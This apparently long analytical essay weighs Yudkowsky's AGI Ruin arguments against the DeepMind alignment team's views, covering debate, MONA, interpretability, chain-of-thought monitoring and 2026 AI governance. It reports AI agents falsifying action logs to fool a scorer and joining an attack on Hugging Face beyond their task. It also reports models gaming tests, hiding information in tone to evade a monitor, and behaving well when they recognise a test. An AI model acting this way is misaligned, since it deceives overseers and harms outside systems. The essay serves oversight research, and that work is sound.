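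At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' records showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsified entries. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer, and they did not try to disguise their written reasoning. A deceptively aligned system would instead have behaved well until it could safely stop, but it would also need the willingness to falsify evidence that these agents showed.

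The impossible tasks explain why the agents started looking for a way to cheat, but not why more than 90 per cent of those already active on the board joined an attack that they recognized as unethical and outside their task. Whoever set the tasks shares some of the blame for the cheating, but not for the attack. The agents could also have refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum page about the report, quotes one that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

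Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. That may well be correct, but it is also how Yudkowsky and the DeepMind team expected the danger to arise.

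Rerunning the benchmark with only solvable tasks would show whether the agents start cheating only when a task is impossible. Investigators would have to examine the training to find out where the goal came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such an inquiry to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

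## Whether people can check what powerful systems think and do

METR could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face attack because the agents wrote down their reasons and did not disguise them. Yudkowsky expected checks like this to fail on stronger systems. In arguments 25 to 33 of *AGI Ruin*, he claims that people will not be able to judge a powerful AI by what it does, what it writes or what goes on inside it. He adds in argument 17 that developers have no general way to give a system a particular inner property, such as honesty, or to confirm that the property is there.

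### What the respondents conceded

The commenters in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* accept many of these claims but resist the conclusion. The table counts only ratings with a comment, and "agreed" includes "mostly agreed".

| Yudkowsky's claim | Agreed | Unsure | Disagreed | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17. Developers cannot instil or verify inner properties | 3 | 0 | 2 | Interpretability could make this possible |
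| 20. Human raters make predictable errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | Oversight could be smarter than the model |
| 25. Nobody knows what happens inside a network | 3 | 1 | 0 | Understanding may improve, perhaps in time |
| 26. Spotting a hostile system does not produce a safe one | 4 | 0 | 0 | Spotting it would still help a great deal |
| 27. Training against a detector teaches concealment | 2 | 1 | 0 | It might produce an aligned model instead |
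| 29. People cannot judge an output's consequences by inspecting it | 2 | 0 | 0 | They may be able to judge the reasoning behind it |
| 30. No output that people can check is powerful enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | Checking is easier than producing |
| 31. Behaviour cannot reveal what an AI wants to hide | 3 | 1 | 0 | Interpretability looks beyond behaviour |
| 32. Imitating human words is not enough for a powerful system | 1 | 1 | 0 | Typical plans do not rely on imitation |
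| 33. AI thinks in utterly alien concepts | 1 | 2 | 1 | Different minds may learn the same concepts |

Argument 30 was the only one that respondents rejected outright. One objected to its assumption that somebody has to perform a pivotal act. The other thought people could check work they could not have produced, as anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two. Yudkowsky answers that people could not fully verify a plan from a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them, let alone one from something cleverer.

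People can check a completed sudoku against exact rules, so the solver's honesty does not matter. Checking most important plans is more like surveying a house. A surveyor can find ordinary faults far faster than anyone could build one, but a builder who knows where surveyors look can put the faults elsewhere. One of the two respondents who accepted argument 29 pointed out that in many important fields people cannot observe an action's consequences or trace them to their cause. The other hoped to overcome this problem by evaluating the system's reasoning.

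In argument 26, Yudkowsky imagined DeepMind refusing to run a hostile system and Facebook's AI laboratory destroying the world two years later. One respondent said that conclusive evidence that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would "massively" change the position of the companies and the rest of the world. Another hoped that developers could use interpretability as part of their oversight to prevent the hostile system from arising.

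That second hope requires an AI to have concepts that people can recognize. A respondent who disagreed with argument 33 cited the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds will learn the same concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is structured. A system that learned about trees and promises as people do would be much easier to interpret than one whose concepts people have no words for.

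### Debate between models

Debate is meant to make oversight more capable than the model being overseen by giving the judge help from a system as capable as that model. Two such systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge, who is weaker than both.

Researchers hope that telling the truth will be the best strategy once both systems argue as well as they can. For example, one system might present a thousand-line set of accounts with a single false entry. A judge with time to check only one line can still catch the fraud if the opponent points out that line. Computer scientists have proved results of this kind for idealized debates.

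Kenton, Lindner and Shah, who co-wrote the review, helped test the idea on real language models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used 128 two-choice questions from each of nine question sets. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued the cases, and four models, three of them weaker, acted as judges. The researchers compared debate with the judge answering alone and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

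Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Whether debate beat the judge working alone depended on the task. In reading tests where only the debaters could see the article, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but giving the judge the article worked better.

The harder test used questions on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately with a debate than without one, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Pro 1.5 was no less able than the debaters.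 If they are right, debate had a small benefit or none.

The results were more encouraging when the stronger model could choose which answer to argue for. On the questions without hidden information, it chose the correct answer 84 per cent of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would be right equally often, but would reward all its mistakes, and training on those rewards would reinforce them. Judges in consultancy came close to always agreeing, since they found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Judges in debate caught far more of the wrong answers, though they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

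Everyday use of AI is closer to consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge of a consultant. It also cites an experiment with human consultants in which many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Kenton and colleagues called their findings weakly promising. They had only prompted the models to debate, whereas the theory concerns systems trained at debate until neither can improve. The models had also been trained to be honest, which may have put the debater defending the wrong answer at a disadvantage. It was mildly discouraging that neither extra rounds of argument nor choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made judges noticeably more accurate. Stronger debaters did make judges slightly more accurate, as the method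 requires.

Theorists have also found that a dishonest debater might break a false argument into so many plausible steps that its opponent can recognize the conclusion as wrong but cannot find the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes research on when debate can succeed despite such obfuscated arguments. It also describes research on how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Since 2022, debate has gained some theoretical support but less experimental support. The 2024 results do not test the main hope for debate, which is that training systems by debate will make them honest.

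### Rewarding steps instead of results

The team's second hope is process-based feedback, which rewards each step a system takes and ignores the outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops a version called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Varma, Lindner and Shah, who all signed the review, worked on it.

The method addresses specification gaming that takes more than one step. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* that maximizes

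*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward for taking that action in situation *s*, and *V* is the total reward the system can expect from the next situation, *s*′, onwards. The second term lets a system learn to do something useless or harmful now because it will bring a high score later. MONA removes that term. It favours the action that maximizes

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*),

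where *A* is an overseer's estimate, made before the outcome is known, of how useful the action will be. The system can still learn long plans, but only from an overseer who expects each step to help.

In the simplest of the three experiments, an agent on a grid earns one point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. As an example with invented move counts, suppose the honest route takes 5 moves and scores 0.95, while pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing two boxes into the hole takes 15 moves and scores 1.85. Ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera because the later points outweigh the penalty for the early moves. With MONA, the agent immediately loses 0.01 for blocking the camera and earns no approval, so it does not learn to do it.

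The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that earned reward for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

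The third experiment is directly about hidden reasoning. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

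After ordinary training, the model made better decisions than anyone could without knowing the nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income and needed careful consideration. The model trained with MONA decided about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

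The experiment shows that a model can pass information through text that a monitor does not flag, and that ordinary training can produce this habit. It does not clearly demonstrate argument 27, in which training against a detector teaches concealment, because it does not show that the monitor caused the habit. In one run, the researchers got a sign wrong and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

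The researchers also found that the protection is easily lost. The hidden signals came back when they based the overseer's approval on how well a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves several problems unsolved. It does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just lists the expected answers. The system also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking, and it will not learn good plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee, such as the AlphaGo move that experts first took for a blunder. The researchers do not recommend the method for present systems, because those systems can still do only limited harm.

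This last drawback raises the dispute over argument 30 again. Most work on oversight tries to help people understand more plans, while MONA confines a system to plans they can already understand. Yudkowsky thinks such a system is too weak to matter. Farquhar and colleagues think it could still greatly exceed human performance, since an overseer can recognize a good step without having thought of it. Their experiments were too small to settle this, with only two steps in each language-model task. But they are better evidence than the team had in 2022 that feedback on steps can prevent cheating the overseer can't detect. Industry has meanwhile relied heavily on feedback on outcomes instead, as when DeepSeek trained its reasoning model on whether its final answers were correct.

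### Interpretability as part of training

The respondent who hoped that a hostile system would never arise imagined developers periodically checking a model's internals for signs of deception during training, well before the model was dangerous. If they found any, they could penalize the model for them, or go back to an earlier version and change the training.

Argument 27 applies mainly to penalizing a model for deceptive thoughts during training. Training adjusts the model in many small steps to lower the penalty, and hiding a deceptive thought lowers it just as well as dropping the thought. One respondent called Yudkowsky's wording misleading because it implies that training always produces a model that hides its deception, when nobody knows whether the model would hide such thoughts or drop them.

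Going back is safer but still selects somewhat for concealment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 100 candidate models are deceptive, and that a detector catches 40 of those and never flags an honest one. Discarding the models it catches leaves 60, of which 10 are deceptive. The chance of ending up with a deceptive model drops from one in two to one in six, but the detector cannot catch any of the deceptive models that remain.

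Either approach needs a working detector. From late 2023, many researchers placed their hopes in breaking a language model's activity down into recognizable concepts, and DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on a tool for this, the sparse autoencoder. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, with each concept spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to one concept that people could name.

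In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team compared the tool with a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the list. Both learned from 4,046 examples to recognize harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The researchers then tested them on 3,850 more examples from different sources, which included unfamiliar tricks for getting a model to comply. Some were harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

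The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A single entry from the autoencoder's dictionary could not separate the training examples. About 20 entries together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples, where the researchers had expected them to do better. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap.

The autoencoder did expose a flaw in the data. At first only the harmless examples contained questions, so one of the best entries for telling the two groups apart was one that responded to question marks. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found such flaws equally well with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known concepts. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those concepts,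 even though they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

DeepMind's interpretability team gave the tool a lower priority and then changed its own broader aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team reported disappointment with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and recommended starting with the simplest method and testing it on a task with a measurable result. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made the same case in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarized Nanda's opinion more bluntly, writing that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

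Argument 25 has therefore held up well as a claim about understanding a whole network. But Yudkowsky's own criterion was whether anyone could tell if a system was planning to kill people, and that may not require understanding the rest of it. The DeepMind team gives an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal numbers associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

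The result supports Yudkowsky on argument 31, since good behaviour had misled the testers. It also supports the respondent who answered that people with interpretability tools don't have to rely on behaviour. But the method was crude, and removing the pattern might have changed other things about the model. Researchers also have to know what they are looking for. They can easily collect harmful requests to train a probe, but nobody has examples of what a model thinks while secretly planning a takeover. DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector that recognizes only explicit thoughts about lying could do very well in tests and still miss strategic deception.

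Tools that need little compute and answer narrow questions have worked better than the team might have expected in 2022. None of these studies used such a tool throughout training to keep a deceptive model from forming, so they don't confirm the hope that this would work or measure how much concealment it would cause.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models gave developers another way to check a system, one that few people had relied on in 2022. These models write out a chain of thought before answering, and a person or another AI can monitor it for signs of bad intentions. One respondent made a similar proposal for argument 29, which was to judge the reasoning when people can't see the consequences.

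In July 2025 researchers from several rival companies, with Shah and Krakovna among them, published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning "new and fragile". On hard problems a model has to use this text as working memory, so at least some of its real thinking should appear there. This may not last. If training rewards only correct answers, a model may start to write in a shorthand that people cannot follow. Rewarding reassuring text may make it a less accurate record of the model's thinking, and new kinds of network might reason without writing anything. The researchers urged developers to measure how well they can monitor each model and to consider the result when deciding how to train and release it.

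In September 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. This is the kind of decline that the joint paper warned about, and it occurred in one of the strongest systems available, where monitoring matters most. But one model does not establish a trend, and text can become harder to follow for reasons other than deliberate concealment. Two months earlier, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had still explained themselves in plain language.

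Yudkowsky wrote in argument 32 that words trace only the surface of human thought. Chains of thought have been more informative than that suggests, though the loan experiment shows how much information an innocent-looking text can hide. A developer who sees a bad intention in the text must now decide whether to penalize the model for it, which is the choice described in argument 27. The penalty may remove the intention or only stop the model from writing it down, and nobody could tell which from the text alone.

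## Whether survival depends on one decisive act by an AI system

Better oversight reduces the risk only from developers who use it. Yudkowsky argued that somebody must perform a pivotal act, a single action powerful enough to stop all the careless developers. This is argument 6 on his list and one of the four that the DeepMind respondents rejected most.

### Why the argument needs a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's argument 7 is that no weak AI system could end the danger. If one could, developers could make mistakes in aligning it and try again. He says developers cannot stop their rivals today because the rivals are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. An AI that made this possible would have to do things its developers could not work out themselves. He dismissed milder ideas, such as having GPT-4 explain science to people on Twitter, because they would not stop a rival.

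Argument 9 adds that developers would have to run such a system even though it could kill everybody. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. If nobody needs a pivotal act, developers can delay their one critical attempt at alignment for as long as everyone else does.

### How the respondents divided

According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, the team agreed that the "acute risk period", in which somebody could build an AGI that destroys the world, has to end. The team did not agree that a small group has to end it through one sudden action. One respondent thought a strategy that people could understand and carry out at human speed would probably be enough. Another thought people could end the period without an AGI.

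The respondent who objected most strongly thought Yudkowsky had the situation almost backwards when he imagined a tiny group responsible for saving the world. The respondent expected a tiny group to want an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI, while the vast majority of people would prefer many limited systems that could still create great wealth. The respondent also thought an AGI would be more useful for explaining the risks of misalignment, improving regulation or speeding up alignment research than for a pivotal act.

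The team was more divided on the related arguments. The table includes only ratings that came with a comment, and its "agreed" and "disagreed" counts include the "mostly" ratings.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Agreed | Unsure | Disagreed | Main point at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. The world cannot just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 | Whether partial cooperation could buy enough time |
| 5. Building only a very weak system is not enough | 2 | 0 | 3 | Whether narrow AI could help people cooperate |
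| 7. No weak system can perform a pivotal act | 3 | 0 | 1 | How much the act has to achieve |
| 9. Developers must run a system able to kill everybody | 2 | 0 | 2 | Whether people could end the danger without one |

Much of the disagreement about argument 7 comes from its wording. All three respondents who accepted it added a condition, for example that the act has to prevent any other AGI from ever existing. With such a condition, they could accept the argument and still think the act is unnecessary.

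On argument 4, one respondent thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that Western AI companies could cooperate and this might be enough, especially if AGI was close. Another thought an agreement not to build AGI was unlikely, but that extreme circumstances can produce extreme changes in world politics. Two of the three who rejected argument 5 did so "more on principle". They thought researchers should look for ways to end the danger with fairly narrow systems, but did not claim that anyone had found one.

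A reader asked whether the team thought a pivotal act was unlikely to be necessary, or worried that planning for one would have bad effects, such as groups competing to build a powerful AGI. Krakovna answered that the disagreement was mainly about probability. She thought most of the team would consider it unlikely that a small group must transform the situation with a single action. They also disliked the idea, partly for reasons Critch had given.

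### A political forecast

The respondents were right that a danger can end without a single decisive act. Health workers eradicated smallpox through years of vaccination campaigns involving many governments. AI differs from smallpox in that companies compete to build stronger AI systems, whereas no company profited from spreading the disease.

Yudkowsky's case therefore relies on argument 4, which is a forecast about politics as much as technology. The respondents made a more hopeful forecast, and neither side could prove its own. Yudkowsky thinks survival depends on a few developers aligning a very powerful system, whereas the respondents think it could depend on many companies and governments holding back for long enough, which would make much of the problem political rather than technical.

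A low probability that a pivotal act is necessary does not imply a high probability of survival, because people may not take another way to end the danger even if one exists. The consensus threat model, which applies only if a catastrophe happens, includes an inadequate response to warning shots, the same political failure that Yudkowsky expected.

Using AI to bring about cooperation could also be dangerous. An AI that could persuade reluctant governments to change their policies would have much the same opportunity to take over as the trusted adviser that one respondent described under argument 2. It would be safer to have the AI produce evidence that people can check, such as a demonstration of misalignment, and leave the persuading to people.

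Rejecting the pivotal act would not stop companies from running dangerous systems either. A respondent who mostly disagreed with argument 9 still expected people to run unsafe AGIs for other purposes, which cooperation would also have to prevent.

### How much cooperation would be enough

The team did not say how much cooperation its position requires, but its comments suggest four conditions:

- The agreement covers every developer who could otherwise build a dangerous AGI while it lasts.
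- It takes effect before anyone runs a system that could kill everybody, including inside a company.
- Outsiders can check whether developers comply, and somebody can stop those who do not.
- It lasts until developers know how to align stronger systems.

An agreement among Western companies could meet the first condition if everyone else was far enough behind. The agreement could be temporary if researchers solved alignment before it ended.

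### The turn towards restraint in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field. The respondents' position therefore also has a technical requirement, although monitoring AI development may be easier than aligning a system that could defeat humanity.

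The same month, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test advanced models across the industry. In August, Siegler (2026) described the leading developers as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* but noted they had no formal agreement to slow down.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

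Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Hassabis among the supporters, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Hassabis's support was not a statement by the alignment team.

This supports the respondent who thought Western companies could cooperate. It also fits the comment about extreme circumstances, since Amodei made his proposal only two months after the attack. But it is easy for a company to endorse a slower pace before it has to give something up.

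### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it said it would also pause other training of its most capable models. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was already in use by early December.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to areas such as safety and monitoring, but continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News'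 *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Anthropic still decides when the delay ends. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Alignment and security research are exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

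Independent evaluators could make such promises easier to check. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has agreed to allow at least some form of independent evaluation. But access alone does not let an evaluator stop a training run.

Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He doubts that the tradeoff is worthwhile because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

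### What governments did

Alberto writes that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the government's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it provides for external auditors but not for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. These measures may uncover dangerous behaviour, but they do not limit how capable a model can become.

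The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its aims included sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but they did not put this in a written statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports the agreement and quotes Trump's opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

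These contacts could make a later agreement easier, but they don't limit AI development in either country. No major government decided to stop the development of AGI in 2026, so Yudkowsky's argument 4 held up that year in its narrow form. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

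The legislation he outlines in that essay would come closer to the respondents' position. Government agencies or licensed organizations would have to test models, and the law would block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Tech Trenches reports that he also wants every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such a law could bind companies that did not want to slow down, but it was only a proposal in early December.

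### Whether Western cooperation could buy enough time

A US law would not apply to China, so its value depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

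This somewhat supports the respondent who thought cooperation among Western companies might be enough. ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to hold back finished models for longer. The rule would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. But it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, where a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe before release.

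China's cooperation would be harder to get on Amodei's terms, because a plan that requires China to stay behind gives it little reason to join. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

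The time gained so far is also short. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but Anthropic has gained six weeks. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping.

A stronger test of the respondents' position would be for a regulator to block a profitable model against its developer's wishes while rival companies obeyed the same rule. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic could not test this because both companies paused voluntarily.

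## What the team kept and changed in its later statements

The eight respondents gave their opinions on cooperation, oversight and deception in 2022. Members of the alignment team returned to these questions in a strategy talk in March 2023, in Krakovna's notes on the two 2022 posts, in summaries of the team's work in 2024 and 2026, and in a technical plan in 2025. They kept most of their account of how AI could go wrong and made much larger changes to their plans for preventing it.

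The later statements are hard to compare with the 2022 documents, because nobody ran the survey again and the writers had other purposes. Krakovna could admit personal doubts in a note under her own post. The 2025 plan is a company paper with thirty authors, so it more likely contains what they could all accept. Five of the review's eight authors signed it: Shah, Lindner, Krakovna, Varma and Kenton. Phuong, Kumar and Catt did not, but that is no sign that they disagreed, and Phuong had contributed to the company's safety policy two months earlier.

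The team also grew. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported growth of 39 per cent in 2023 and another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024. In the comments, one of them put the team's size at between 30 and 50 people, depending on whom one counts. A later statement may therefore differ because new people wrote it or because it answers a new question, even if nobody changed their mind.

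### The cause of misalignment

In March 2023 a team member presented the strategy at a seminar for people training to become alignment researchers. The talk gave the alignment team's views without DeepMind's endorsement. It described the danger almost word for word as the consensus threat model had four months earlier.

In 2022 only some of the group thought that a misaligned planner would arise mainly during RLHF. In the talk, the speaker presented this as the team's expectation, arguing that RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed. The team may have become more confident, or the speaker may just have been summarizing more briefly. The speaker added that such a system would pursue its goal coherently in new situations, though not necessarily all of them, and might not become a perfect maximizer.

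Krakovna still endorsed the consensus model when she looked back at *Clarifying AI X-risk*, probably around the end of 2023. She wanted to add Soares's "Deep Deceptiveness" to the review. In that account, developers cannot easily remove a system's tendency to deceive without also damaging its general abilities. She would probably classify it as specification gaming, assuming that people cannot reliably tell deceptive reasoning from honest reasoning even when they give feedback on the reasoning itself. People then could not give better feedback, which is the usual remedy, so this kind of specification gaming would be much harder to fix than the kinds in the review.

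Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, replaced the review's classification with four areas of risk. They grouped risks by what would prevent them, while the review had grouped them by technical cause and by path to catastrophe.

| Area | What happens | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to do harm that its developer does not want | Covered |
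| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | Covered |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Left mostly to new norms and institutions |

An AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. An AI is misaligned if it gives people answers that it knows are wrong but that pass their checks. The areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

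The plan differs from the review in which risks it covers. Critch's story of companies that automate themselves and use up what people need would mostly be a structural risk, so it falls outside the plan. Shah and colleagues leave such risks out because an AI developer can do little about them alone. They did not conclude that the story was implausible. The plan does include misuse, which the review had left out by excluding catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions. It also covers any harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", which includes many disasters short of an existential catastrophe.

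The word "knowingly" in the team's 2025 definition of misalignment continues its 2022 idea of intent alignment, which it illustrated with a taxi driver who takes the long way round on purpose. But the 2022 review called a system misaligned if its goal was not the one its designers intended, even if it hadn't done anything yet, while the 2025 definition refers to the harm the system causes.

The 2025 definition also doesn't require the system to have a plan. Shah and colleagues use "know" very loosely, to include a model with an instinctive bias and one whose training has made it sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. They also include harm that the model doesn't try to hide. Wentworth had argued in 2022 that RLHF would teach models habits of misleading people without any conscious scheme. Many of those habits would count as misalignment under the definition, but including them does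 not show that Shah and colleagues had come to think scheming less likely.

### How likely deception is

The March 2023 talk included the hope that the most harmful outcomes happen when an AI "knows" it is doing something people do not want. If so, researchers can concentrate on that case. Shah's position on this point looks stable, since he had put a similar argument to Wentworth four months earlier and the 2025 definition centres on the same idea.

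Krakovna was less sure about deceptive alignment, a step the whole group had accepted in 2022. In her note on the consensus model, she wrote that she remained uncertain how likely it was to arise in large language models, because a system must pursue goals strongly enough for it to arise. The consensus model is conditional on a catastrophe, so her doubt need not conflict with it. But she was comparing deceptive alignment with other ways AI could cause harm, and that comparison bears on which account is most likely. Her use of "remain" suggests she may already have had this doubt in 2022.

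Her note on *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives some of the reasons. The best language models of the time seemed to her "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability". She still expected them to be one of the safest routes to AGI for avoiding systems that judge plans only by their outcomes. She also thought that models' usefulness for alignment research, such as criticizing answers and writing tests for other models, was a little ahead of their ability to deceive and manipulate, though she said this could change.

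She wrote this before developers began training models to reason at length and work alone for hours. Cases such as the Hugging Face attack have since made her evidence about language models outdated, whatever she now concludes from those cases.

### How the company's safety policy came to cover deception

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, is the company's policy for severe risks from its strongest models. It defines "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching a level and then decides how to respond. Shah helped write the first two versions, and Lindner, Krakovna and Phuong contributed to the second.

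| Version | Treatment of misaligned AI | Response when a model reaches the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | A possible future addition | None specified |
| 2.0, February 2025 | An exploratory section on deceptive alignment, with two levels of "instrumental reasoning" | Automated monitoring at Level 1, further research at Level 2 |
| 3.0, September 2025 | The same two levels under the heading "Misalignment", for illustration only | Monitoring is one possibility, with no conditions for release |
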